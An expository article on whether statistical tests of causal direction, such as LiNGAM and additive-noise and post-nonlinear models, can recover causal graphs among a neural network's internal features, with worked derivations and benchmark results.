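# Can tests of causal direction recover causal graphs among a neural network's internal features when the mechanisms are non-invertible?

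## Causal graphs, direction tests and the inside of a neural network

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics concerned with inferring from data which variables influence which. The results are usually shown as a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For data collected without experiments, statisticians have developed direction tests to infer which of two statistically dependent variables is the cause. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, also uses causal graphs. In these graphs, the nodes represent internal quantities of a network, often called features, and the arrows represent the influence of one feature on another.

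Direction tests mostly cannot recover such a graph from values recorded while a network runs normally. Part of the reason is that many functions inside a network are non-invertible, meaning that they send different inputs to the same output, so information is lost. A test can still identify direction across a non-invertible step if random noise enters after it. The larger problem is that the tests depend on each unit having independent noise, and a network's units have none.

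### Observing a value and setting it

Behind a causal graph stands a fuller object, the structural causal model. In the definition that Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, adopt, each variable Xⱼ has an equation

Xⱼ = fⱼ(direct causes of Xⱼ, Nⱼ).

The function fⱼ is the mechanism, and the noise term Nⱼ covers whatever else affects Xⱼ. The noise terms of different variables are independent of one another. The equations define a graph with an arrow into each Xⱼ from each of its direct causes. If no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

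The equations also determine the effects of an intervention, which replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where a high flame is normally good evidence that the gas knob is set to high. If someone makes the flame high by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it, the flame is no longer evidence about the knob.

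A small numerical case shows how far the two can come apart. It is a derivation built on the running example that Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, uses, with the coefficients set to 1:

X = E_X, Y = X + E_Y, W = Y + E_W,

where the three noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The graph is X → Y → W. Suppose an observer sees Y = 2. Since X and E_Y contribute to Y on equal terms, each accounts for half of it on average, so the mean of X is 1. The mean of W is 2. Now suppose instead that an experimenter sets Y to 2. The equation for Y disappears, X goes on being E_X with mean 0, and W again has mean 2.

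The trouble is that the observations fit other graphs equally well. From the equations, the variances of X, Y and W are 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3. The covariance of X and Y is 1, that of Y and W is 2, and that of X and W is 1. Take next a model in which Y comes first, with variance 2, and

X = Y/2 + noise of variance 1/2, W = Y + noise of variance 1.

Here X has variance 2/4 + 1/2 = 1 and W has variance 3; the covariances are 2/2 = 1 for X and Y, 2 for Y and W, and 2/2 = 1 for X and W. Or let W come first, with variance 3, and

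Y = 2W/3 + noise of variance 2/3, X = Y/2 + noise of variance 1/2.

Then Y has variance 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 and X has variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the covariances are 2 for Y and W, 2/2 = 1 for X and Y, and 2/2 = 1 for X and W. The three variances and three covariances are the same in all three models. Since the variables are Gaussian with mean 0, the models therefore have the same joint distribution, but interventions do not have the same effects in all three.

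| Graph | Observe Y = 2: means of X, W | Set Y = 2: means of X, W | Set X = 2: mean of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → W | 1, 2 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| X ← Y → W | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| X ← Y ← W | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0 |

### Why arrows stay undirected

The oldest general approach to causal discovery relies on conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither provides any further information about the other. Under the Markov condition, each variable in a causal graph is independent of everything not downstream of it, given its direct causes. All three graphs in the table therefore imply that X and W are independent given Y, and they imply no other independence. They form a Markov equivalence class, so no test of conditional independence can distinguish them.

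Patterns of independence reveal the direction of some arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if X and W are independent but become dependent given Y, the only DAG that fits is X → Y ← W. Here Y is an unshielded collider, a node where arrows meet from two variables that no arrow joins. In graphs with many unshielded colliders, the direction of few arrows remains undetermined.

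How much of the arrows' direction remains undetermined therefore depends on the graph, and the simulations of Kugler and colleagues show both extremes. On 50-variable chains without colliders, the equivalence class has 50 members, one for each node where the arrows could start. The FLOP algorithm, which outputs an equivalence class, found which variables were neighbours, but its arrows came from a randomly chosen member of the class. It did worse than DirectLiNGAM, a method that also uses the shape of the noise. On random graphs with the same number of variables, the classes were small and FLOP did better, even though the data met every assumption of DirectLiNGAM.

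With only two variables, X → Y and Y → X both imply dependence and nothing more, so dependence alone can't distinguish them. Direction tests distinguish them by assuming something about the mechanism and the noise, for instance that the mechanism is linear and the noise non-Gaussian (the LiNGAM model) or that the noise is added to a function of the cause (the additive-noise model). Some such restriction is unavoidable. Ni shows that, for categorical variables, a model in either direction can reproduce the same table of joint frequencies if functions and noise terms may take any form.

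### Causal sufficiency, and two meanings of "faithfulness"

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of two recorded ones. A variant of the example above, also a derivation, violates this assumption. Let X have no effect on Y, and let a hidden variable H drive both, so that X = H + E_X and Y = H + E_Y. As before, W = Y + E_W, and H and the noise terms each have variance 1. W depends on the other variables only through Y, so X and W are still independent given Y, as in the chain. The slope of a regression of Y on X is their covariance divided by the variance of X, which is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. An analyst who assumes sufficiency and reads the data as the chain X → Y → W will therefore report an effect of 1/2 when the true effect is zero. Two features in the same layer of a network are related in the same way when the layer below is not recorded, because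 both are functions of that layer.

Causal faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition: every independence in the data follows from the graph. It can fail through cancellation, as in an example from *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026). Let Y = αX + E_Y and Z = βY − αβX + E_Z. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Z = αβX + βE_Y − αβX + E_Z = βE_Y + E_Z.

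X can influence Z along two routes whose effects cancel, leaving no dependence between X and Z in the data. In linear models, the coefficients that cancel exactly have measure zero, so most analysts ignore the possibility.

Determinism is harder to ignore. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z where Y = f(X) with no noise term. Given X, Y is constant and therefore independent of Z, even though Y directly causes Z. The PC algorithm, a standard procedure that starts with every pair of variables joined and deletes a link wherever it finds a conditional independence, will therefore remove the link between Y and Z. It will also remove the link between X and Z, because those two are independent given Y, which leaves Z unconnected to either variable. This happens for every function f, invertible or not, and does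 not depend on a coincidence of coefficients. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) lists exclusive-or relations alongside determinism as another source of trouble. For example, if C records whether two fair coins differ, C is independent of each coin taken singly, though both coins cause it.

In interpretability the same word has an unrelated meaning. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that researchers put forward as the explanation of some behaviour, and its faithfulness is a measure of how well that part does the work of the whole. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compute it by mean ablation: they hold every node outside the circuit at its average value over a data set and run the network. If m is a score for the behaviour, such as the network's preference for the right form of a verb,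 then

circuit faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full network) − m(empty)),

where "empty" means that all nodes sit at their averages. With scores of 4 for the full network, 1 for the empty circuit and 3.4 for the proposed circuit, the result is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

This number depends a good deal on the choice of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known language-model circuit and found that ablating connections instead of nodes changed its score, with one version reaching a median well above 100%. Circuit faithfulness and causal faithfulness are also separate properties, and a good result on one is not evidence about the other. For example, a full network counted as its own circuit has a circuit faithfulness of exactly 1, but it violates causal faithfulness because its units are deterministic functions of their inputs.

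### Layers, ReLU, pooling and the residual stream

A feedforward layer takes a list of numbers h₁, …, hₙ and computes, for each of its units, a weighted sum

zᵢ = wᵢ₁h₁ + … + wᵢₙhₙ + bᵢ,

with weights and a constant bᵢ that training has fixed. This sum is the unit's pre-activation. A nonlinear function then turns zᵢ into the unit's activation, aᵢ. For a long time the commonest choice was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Positive values pass through unchanged and all others become 0, so an activation of 0 could have come from a pre-activation of −0.5 or of −300.

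Networks for images often also contain pooling steps, which reduce a group of neighbouring activations to a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest, so (5, 1) and (5, 4) both give 5. Average pooling takes the mean, so (1, 5) and (3, 3) both give 3. Neither step is invertible, but they lose different information, because average pooling is a linear function of all its inputs, while a small change to any input of max pooling except the largest has no effect.

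Many current language models use a smoother function than ReLU. Llama 3, the model family that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, uses the SiLU, z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The SiLU is also non-invertible. Its curve dips below zero and comes back up, so pre-activations of −1 and −1.6 both give about −0.269.

Such language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, roughly words or pieces of words. Each block of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward part, usually called an MLP. What ties the blocks together is the residual stream. At each position it is a vector that begins as the representation of the token and to which every block adds its output:

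r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

with a⁽ⁱ⁾ the contribution of attention and m⁽ⁱ⁾ that of the MLP in block i. A single MLP unit, or neuron, adds its activation times one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it. Since the stream is a running sum, a unit in block 20 receives a contribution from block 3 directly as well as through the blocks between. Arrows in a causal graph of the network can therefore skip layers.

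The order of computation is also known in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem of Judea Pearl's by which a known time order is enough to determine the whole graph from the distribution, provided that there are no hidden variables, the Markov condition holds, no arrow is superfluous, and every combination of values has positive probability. Units that are exact functions of earlier units break the last condition, because such a unit can take only one value once its inputs are fixed.

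### Sparse autoencoders and graphs over features

To draw any graph, researchers must first choose the nodes. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the supposed mixture. It is a second, smaller-purpose model, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites an activation vector x as

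x = f₁(x)v₁ + … + f_K(x)v_K + b + ε(x).

The vectors v₁, …, v_K are a learned dictionary of directions, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the reconstruction error. Training favours accurate reconstruction and penalises large coefficients fₖ, so nearly all of them are 0 on any one input. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, the dictionary had 64 times as many directions as the vector had dimensions, yet ε(x) still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. Each coefficient, or latent, is computed by applying a nonlinear function, traditionally ReLU, to a weighted sum. An analyst who uses latents as nodes thus adds a rectification that was not part of the original network.

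Researchers want a graph over such features to explain how a behaviour arises, in steps that a person can read and change. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and traced its completion of the acronym DAG. In their graph, each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group has its own path to the output, through features that promote its first letter. Marks and colleagues used a graph to improve a classifier of professions whose training data made gender a perfect predictor of the label. They removed the features that a human judged irrelevant to the task, which raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 24.4% to 76.0% without any data that separated gender from profession.

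Researchers now dispute whether learned features are the right nodes. In the experiments of Marks and colleagues, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Arora and colleagues traced much of this difference to what was counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs, which mix its units together. With the activations of the units themselves and a better method for scoring their importance, some 200 neurons sufficed for near-perfect circuit faithfulness in a much larger model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its original evidence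 for superposition. The outcome of this dispute matters less for direction tests than one might expect, because a neuron's activation and a latent's coefficient are both exact functions of earlier activations.

Finding the arrows is a separate problem from finding the nodes. A sparse autoencoder learns only from recorded activations, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) classes it as a correlational method because its training never tests whether changing a latent would change anything downstream. Researchers usually find the arrows by intervening on the network or by using gradients to approximate the effect of an intervention. Exact interventions on every node are too slow when there are very many candidates, so Marks and colleagues used approximations. A test that could infer the arrows from recorded activations would avoid the need for interventions.

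## How direction tests tell cause from effect

Most direction tests for two variables follow the same procedure. An analyst fits a function that predicts Y from X and computes the residual, the part of Y that the prediction misses. If X causes Y and the fitted function has the right form, the residual is the noise term of Y and is therefore independent of X. The analyst then predicts X from Y and checks whether the new residual is independent of Y, which it usually is not when X causes Y.

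Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, first check whether X and Y are dependent, since otherwise there is no arrow to orient. They then test each direction separately, and each can pass or fail, which gives four outcomes. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, interpret them as follows.

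| Is the residual of Y independent of X? | Is the residual of X independent of Y? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | X causes Y |
| No | Yes | Y causes X |
| Yes | Yes | No conclusion: the direction is not identifiable, or the sample is too small |
| No | No | No conclusion: the assumed kind of model is probably wrong |

A correlation coefficient cannot be used for this check, because least-squares fitting makes the residual uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions. The usual choice is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which roughly measures whether observations that are close together in one variable also tend to be close in the other. With a suitable measure of closeness, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

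Hoyer and colleagues tried the procedure on data from the Old Faithful geyser. A model in which the length of an eruption determines the wait until the next one had a p-value of 0.5, so they had no reason to reject it. The reverse model had a p-value of 4.4 × 10⁻⁹. When they instead paired each wait with the eruption that followed it, the test rejected both directions. Their results for altitude and temperature at 349 German weather stations were less clear-cut. The p-value was 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for "temperature causes altitude" and 0.017 for "altitude causes temperature". They counted this as a success, although both directions fail at the 2% threshold they used in their simulations. Whether to test each direction against a threshold or just prefer the better of the two has remained an issue since.

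### Linear mechanisms with non-Gaussian noise

LiNGAM is the easiest case to derive by hand. Let X and E be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + E. X and E each have variance 2²/12 = 1/3, so Y has variance 2/3. The covariance of X and Y is 1/3.

In the true direction, the regression slope is (1/3)/(1/3) = 1 and the residual is Y − X = E. It is uniform between −1 and 1 whatever the value of X. In the reverse direction, the slope is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 and the residual is

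R = X − Y/2 = X − (X + E)/2 = (X − E)/2.

This residual is uncorrelated with Y:

Cov(R, Y) = ½ Cov(X − E, X + E) = ½ (Var X − Var E) = 0.

Yet the residual R depends on Y. Y equals 2 only when X and E both equal 1, which makes R equal 0. If Y = 0, then E = −X and R = X, so R can be anything from −1 to 1. In general, when Y = y, R is uniform between −(1 − |y|/2) and 1 − |y|/2.

Fitting a curve instead of a line would not help. The range of R is symmetric around 0 for every value of Y, so the mean of X given Y is exactly Y/2, and no curve predicts X better than this line. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) shows that an additive-noise model fits in a given direction only if the residual from the conditional mean is independent of the predictor. Here the residual R depends on Y, so no additive-noise model from Y to X fits these data.

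When X and E are Gaussian with equal variance, X − E and X + E are again uncorrelated. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so this time both directions pass. Ni traces the difference to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Y and R are both weighted sums of X and E, so they can be independent only if X and E are Gaussian.

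### Ordering many variables

For more than two variables, LiNGAM is a special case of independent component analysis (ICA), the signal-processing problem of recovering independent non-Gaussian signals from several recorded mixtures of them, such as microphone recordings of several speakers. In a linear causal model, the noise terms are the signals, and each observed variable is a mixture of them. ICA leaves the order and scale of the signals undetermined, but requiring the graph to have no cycles determines both.

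In the example above, suppose ICA returns the signals 3(Y − X) and −2X. Each is a scaled copy of one variable's noise term, and the formula for a noise term always contains its own variable. Since −2X does not contain Y, it must be the scaled noise term of X, so 3(Y − X) is that of Y. Dividing each signal by the weight of its own variable gives X = E_X and Y − X = E_Y. The second equation is Y = X + E_Y, so the arrow runs from X to Y.

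The numerical search inside ICA can get stuck at a poor solution (*TSLiNGAM*, 2023). *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) avoids this by replacing the search with a fixed number of regressions. *Redefining the Shortest Path Problem Formulation of the Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model* (2024) describes the steps. The algorithm regresses all other variables on each candidate and selects the candidate that is most nearly independent of the resulting residuals. It puts that variable first in the causal order, replaces the others with their residuals, and repeats.

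The algorithm can orient the chain from the previous section, X = E_X, Y = X + E_Y and W = Y + E_W, if the noise is non-Gaussian, although tests of conditional independence cannot. Regressing Y and W on X leaves the residuals E_Y and E_Y + E_W, both independent of X, so X comes first. Regressing X on Y or W instead leaves a residual that shares noise terms with the regressor and depends on it. The residuals E_Y and E_Y + E_W are related in the same way as X and X + E above, so Y comes second and W last. A final regression of W on X and Y gives a coefficient of 0 for X and 1 for Y, so there is no direct arrow from X to W.

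Shimizu and colleagues guarantee the right answer only if the data strictly follow the model. Each round uses the residuals from the previous one, so an early mistake affects every later round.

### Curved mechanisms and a distorted output

The additive-noise model, Y = f(X) + E, allows the mechanism f to be curved. In the true direction, the distribution of Y has the same shape for every value of X, and f(X) only shifts it up or down. In the reverse direction, the distribution of X usually changes shape with Y, because knowing Y confines X to a narrower range where f is steep than where it is nearly flat. A reverse model with independent additive noise cannot reproduce this change in spread.

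Hoyer and colleagues proved that this asymmetry is the normal case when all densities are positive everywhere and the functions and densities are smooth. For a given f and noise distribution, the distributions of X that allow a reverse model form a family with at most three dimensions, within an infinite-dimensional space of possible distributions. If X and E are both Gaussian, a reverse model exists only when f is linear. In their simulations with Y = X + bX³ + E, Gaussian X and E, and 300 observations per trial, the procedure found the right direction once b was far enough from zero, including for positive b, where the function is invertible.

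In *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, first presented in 2009, Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012) study a broader class of models. The post-nonlinear model, Y = g(f(X) + E), applies a second function g after the noise is added, which might represent a sensor that distorts its readings. For instance, if Y = exp(X + E), the noise multiplies the effect of X instead of adding to it, so an additive-noise test may well reject the true direction. Taking logarithms gives log Y − X = E, and the test works again.

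The outer function has to be invertible because the test needs the noise term, and the only way to obtain it is

E = g⁻¹(Y) − f(X).

If g were ReLU and we observed Y = 0 when f(X) = 1, we would know only that 1 + E ≤ 0. E could be −1 or −50, so there would be no single residual to test for independence. In practice g and f are unknown, so Zhang and Hyvärinen train small neural networks u and v to make u(Y) − v(X) as independent of X as possible. They then test the result for independence from X and repeat the process with X and Y swapped.

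### The five exceptions

Theorem 8 of Zhang and Hyvärinen lists every case in which a post-nonlinear model fits in both directions. It assumes that the functions and densities are smooth, that the noise can take any real value, and that the log density of the noise is not linear over any interval. The reverse model has its own outer function, and the conditions apply to X after undoing that function. Additive-noise models have no outer function, so the conditions apply to X itself.

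| Case | Noise term | Cause | Function from cause to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Gaussian | Gaussian | Straight line |
| II | Lopsided | Lopsided | Straight line |
| III | Lopsided | Exponential tail on at least one side, but not of the lopsided family | Always rising or always falling, and levelling off at one end |
| IV | Lopsided | Two-exponential | As in case III |
| V | Two-exponential | Exponential tails on both sides | As in case III |

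"Lopsided" densities here are those whose logarithm has the form c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄. They fall off exponentially on one side and far faster on the other, as the Gumbel distribution does. "Two-exponential" densities are proportional to (c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃e^(c₄v))^(c₅), and include the bell-shaped logistic distribution. In an exponential tail, the slope of the log density approaches a nonzero constant.

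Case I is the linear Gaussian model. An example from Hoyer and colleagues belongs to case II, and it takes only a few lines to verify. Let X and E be independent Gumbel variables and let Y = −X + E. Write A = e^(−X) and B = e^(−E). These are independent exponential variables with mean 1, and

Y = log A − log B = log(A/B).

Now try the reverse function log(1 + e^(−Y)). Since e^(−Y) = B/A, it equals log((A + B)/A), and the reverse residual is

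X − log(1 + e^(−Y)) = −log A − log(A + B) + log A = −log(A + B).

The sum of two such exponential variables is independent of their ratio, so this residual is independent of Y. Both directions pass, even though the true mechanism is linear and the noise is not Gaussian. LiNGAM would still identify the correct direction, because it allows only linear functions and the reverse function is nonlinear. Whether the direction is identifiable thus depends on which alternatives the analyst allows.

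The function is invertible in all five cases, so a non-invertible f rules them all out. Each case also requires the data to follow a particular family of distributions exactly. Real data will hardly ever do so, but they may come close, and then a test needs a very large sample to detect the difference. If the theorem's assumptions don't hold, the causal direction can be impossible to identify even when f is non-invertible. Hoyer and colleagues give an example in which X falls only in two separate intervals, f is constant on each, and the noise is bounded. The data then fill two squares, and their distribution can be exactly symmetric in X and Y.

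### Good prediction does not establish direction

Comparing how well each variable predicts the other cannot replace the independence test, because the result depends on the variables' units. In the uniform example, predicting Y from X leaves a mean squared error of Var E = 1/3, while predicting X from Y leaves Var R = (1/3 + 1/3)/4 = 1/6, so the effect predicts the cause with half the error. Dividing each error by the variance of the predicted variable produces a tie, since (1/3)/(2/3) and (1/6)/(1/3) both equal 1/2. Rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 divides X by 2 and Y by 4, so the errors become (1/3)/16 = 1/48 for Y and (1/6)/4 = 1/24 for X, and the cause predicts better. Rescaling either variable does not change whether the residual is independent of the predictor.

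One published method, RECI, does compare prediction errors, but only after rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 and fitting a deliberately simple function. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026), a preliminary working paper, found that two small changes reduce its accuracy to chance: rescaling to equal variance instead, and using a flexible function, which fits equally well in both directions. The errors that remain after a good fit are therefore little evidence of direction. A dependent residual doesn't prove that the direction is wrong either because, as Ni notes, a badly fitted function leaves dependence even in the true direction. In a neural network, accurate prediction of one unit's activation from another's is likewise no evidence about which of them feeds the other.

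### Accuracy on real pairs

The standard benchmark is the Tübingen collection of cause-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature, or the age of a shellfish and the length of its shell. Mooij and colleagues presented it with 100 pairs from 37 data sets and tested 37 variants of direction tests on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. Each method had to choose a direction for every pair. Pairs from the same data set shared a total weight of one, because several measurements of the same shellfish are not independent trials. The original additive-noise method was right on 63 ± 10% of the weighted pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Mooij and colleagues calculated that, after correction for the number of methods compared, an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 weighted pairs to be statistically significant, and they had only 37.

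The collection has since grown only to 108 pairs. According to *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), it is still the only widely accepted real-world data set of its kind, and its true directions are based on expert knowledge. The accuracy of newer tests of the same general type is still close to the early figure. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports results for two versions of a likelihood-ratio test on 98 pairs. Both were right about 70% of the time when they reached a decision, but 54.1% and 66.3% of the time when forced to decide every pair.

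*FoundCause* (2026) introduces a model trained in advance to infer causal graphs from data and compares it with older methods on 102 pairs. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DirectLiNGAM | 49.0% | 49.8% |
| LiNGAM fitted by ICA | 57.4% | 54.6% |
| SCORE (curved mechanisms, additive Gaussian noise) | 62.7% | 62.1% |
| RECI | 58.8% | 63.7% |
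| SLOPPY (designed for pairs) | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| FoundCause | 76.5% | 68.4% |

DirectLiNGAM is proven correct under its own assumptions, but it did no better than chance. Whether FoundCause or SLOPPY ranks first also depends on the weighting.

Published scores are hard to compare because each team sets its own rules. Stienstra ran several methods on nearly the same pairs and required a decision on every pair. RECI scored about 70.7%, close to its published figure, but only with the type of function that its authors had found to work best on the same data. When the type was fixed in advance, RECI scored between 63% and 65%, in line with the figure from *FoundCause*. Stienstra's own baseline, which has no fitted parameters, sorts one variable by the other and measures how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the result. It scored 74.7%, statistically tied with the best of the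 methods tested.

Such scores probably don't measure how well a method detects causes. Stienstra also ran the compression baseline on noise-free invertible relations, where there should be no asymmetry to find and accuracy should be about 50%. Accuracy averaged 27.6% and varied widely with the shape of the function. On simulated categorical data, the baseline was right every time when the effect was a many-to-one function of the cause and wrong every time when one value of the cause could randomly lead to several values of the effect. Stienstra concludes that the baseline detects which variable is more nearly determined by the other, not which is the cause. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that the benchmark's causes are more often discrete than its effects. A method could therefore score better by choosing the variable with fewer values as the cause, without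 detecting anything causal.

### Tests that can decline to answer

Recent work on statistical inference starts from the problem of methods that force a choice between the two directions. Prakash and colleagues reviewed the field and found that none of the founding papers on LiNGAM, additive-noise or post-nonlinear models gave a formal account of the uncertainty in an inferred direction. A threshold for dependence is hard to set because the analyst sees only an estimate of the noise, and errors in the fitted function can make that estimate depend on the predictor even in the true direction. Mooij and colleagues knew of no theory for how much dependence to tolerate, so they assumed that exactly one direction was correct and picked the one with less dependence.

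For linear models, a later test by Sen and Sen accounts for the estimation error and checks the fit of the line at the same time. Prakash and colleagues applied it in each direction and reported one of the four outcomes. They compared this approach with DirectLiNGAM on 100 simulated data sets per setting, each with 3,000 observations and with X as the cause. When the mechanism was linear and the noise clearly non-Gaussian, both approaches were right every time. When they made the mechanism slightly nonlinear, by raising the distance of X from a fixed point to the power 1.5, DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong direction in all 100 data sets. Resampling the data, a common way to gauge confidence, supported the wrong direction 100% of the time. Sen and Sen's test, applied in each direction, rejected both directions in every data set.

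The paired tests can be inconclusive where DirectLiNGAM finds the right direction. With noise only slightly different from Gaussian, DirectLiNGAM was right in 96% of data sets, while the paired tests were right in 70% and inconclusive in the other 30%. With fully Gaussian data, DirectLiNGAM split 45 to 55 between the two directions, and the paired tests were always inconclusive.

Prakash and colleagues also examined three Tübingen pairs that look roughly linear, and DirectLiNGAM was wrong on all three. Two of the pairs come from experiments in which a ball's speed at one point on a track determines its speed further along. The paired tests found the right direction for one and were inconclusive for the other. They rejected both directions for the third pair, temperature and ozone. Earlier work had found a linear model acceptable for that pair once it included a hidden common cause, which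 may be why neither direction fitted.

*Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (Wang, Kolar and Drton, 2023) extends the idea to more than two variables. Its method reports the set of causal orders that the data do not rule out, assuming additive noise. With two variables, the set may contain either order alone, both or neither, which matches the four outcomes above.

A third approach tries to infer direction even when the model is somewhat wrong. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)*, reason that if only the assumed form of the function is wrong, the true direction violates the model in one respect. The reverse direction violates it in two, because its residual also depends statistically on the presumed cause. They assume that the reverse direction therefore departs further from its model, relative to the test's sampling variability, and choose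 the direction with the smaller departure. On 100 benchmark pairs, the method's false discovery rate was about 18% lower than LiNGAM's. But the assumption may not hold. In the simulation with the slightly bent mechanism, a version that ignores sampling variability failed in every data set, which is why DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong arrow.

These tests do not yet scale to graphs as large as those interpretability researchers draw. Testing each pair of variables separately can produce a cycle, such as X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₁, which an acyclic graph cannot contain. Hoyer and colleagues instead tested whole graphs. They correctly recovered a four-variable example from 500 observations, but considered the approach feasible only up to about seven variables. When the causal order of p variables is unknown, each variable has 2^(p−1) possible sets of direct causes, so each neuron in a 200-neuron circuit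 has 2¹⁹⁹ possible sets.

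## When the non-invertible step comes before the noise

A non-invertible mechanism makes direction easier to infer if the noise enters after it. Let Y = X² + E, where X and E are independent and standard normal. When Y is 9, X is probably near 2.9 or −2.9, so its distribution has two peaks. When Y is 0 or less, the distribution of X has a single peak at 0. By Ni's criterion, a reverse additive-noise model would require the distributions of X for different values of Y to be shifted copies of one noise distribution. Shifting cannot turn one peak into two, so no such model fits.

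A non-invertible f doesn't prevent a test of the true direction, because computing the residual Y − f(X) requires evaluating f but not inverting it. In a neural network, a later unit's pre-activation has roughly the form f(X) + E. It is a weight times ReLU(z), where z is an earlier unit's pre-activation, plus contributions from other units. Those contributions could serve as E only if they were independent of z.

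The observation is older than additive-noise models. Friedman and Nachman (2013), in *Gaussian Process Networks*, a paper first presented in 2000, scored each possible arrow by how probable the data were under a prior that favours smooth functions. They simulated linear, quadratic, cubic and sinusoidal relations with Gaussian noise. For the quadratic and sinusoidal relations, the wrong direction scored as low as a model with no arrow. The two directions were harder to distinguish for the cubic, which they called "borderline-invertible", and could not be distinguished for the linear relation unless the slope was steep. Their score favours the direction that looks more like a smooth function with noise around it, without testing for independence, so it indicates cause only if effects really are such functions of their causes.

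### Corollary 10

Zhang and Hyvärinen proved a formal version of this observation in their Corollary 10, which covers the post-nonlinear model Y = g(f(X) + E) and therefore additive-noise models too. If f is not invertible, the direction is identifiable under the assumptions above for Theorem 8. The smoothness assumption requires f, g and the densities of X and E to be three times differentiable. The noise conditions exclude uniform noise, which is bounded, and Laplace noise, whose log density consists of two straight lines.

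The proof treats two kinds of non-invertible function. If the slope of f is zero only at isolated points, as with X², then Theorem 8 applies, and the function is invertible in all five of the theorem's exceptions. The reverse model may have its own outer function, but undoing an invertible function cannot make f invertible. If f is instead constant over an interval, its slope would have to jump from zero to a nonzero value at the edge of the interval, because the functions in the five exceptions never have zero slope. This contradicts the assumption that f is differentiable.

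ReLU has such a kink, so the contradiction does not arise and the proof fails. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) restates the result for additive noise and concludes that direction is identifiable whenever f sends two inputs to the same output. It too assumes three derivatives, and it requires the slope to be zero at only finitely many points, whereas ReLU is flat on half the line. Later theorems have similar restrictions. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) proves identifiability under Gaussian noise for functions that are nonlinear and nowhere constant. A theorem in *A Critical View of the Structural Causal Model* (2020) is about mechanisms built from neural networks, but it requires activation functions with three derivatives.

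### Which activation functions the corollary covers

The table applies the corollary to four common activation functions, each used as the mechanism f. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth approximation to ReLU. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Function | Three derivatives? | Invertible? | Does Corollary 10 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No, kink at 0 | No, flat below 0 | No |
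| Softplus | Yes | Yes, always rising | No |
| GELU | Yes | No, lowest point −0.17 at z = −0.75 | Yes |
| SiLU | Yes | No, lowest point −0.28 at z = −1.28 | Yes |

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) notes that GELU is curved everywhere and, unlike ReLU, is not monotonic. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the position of the SiLU's lowest point.

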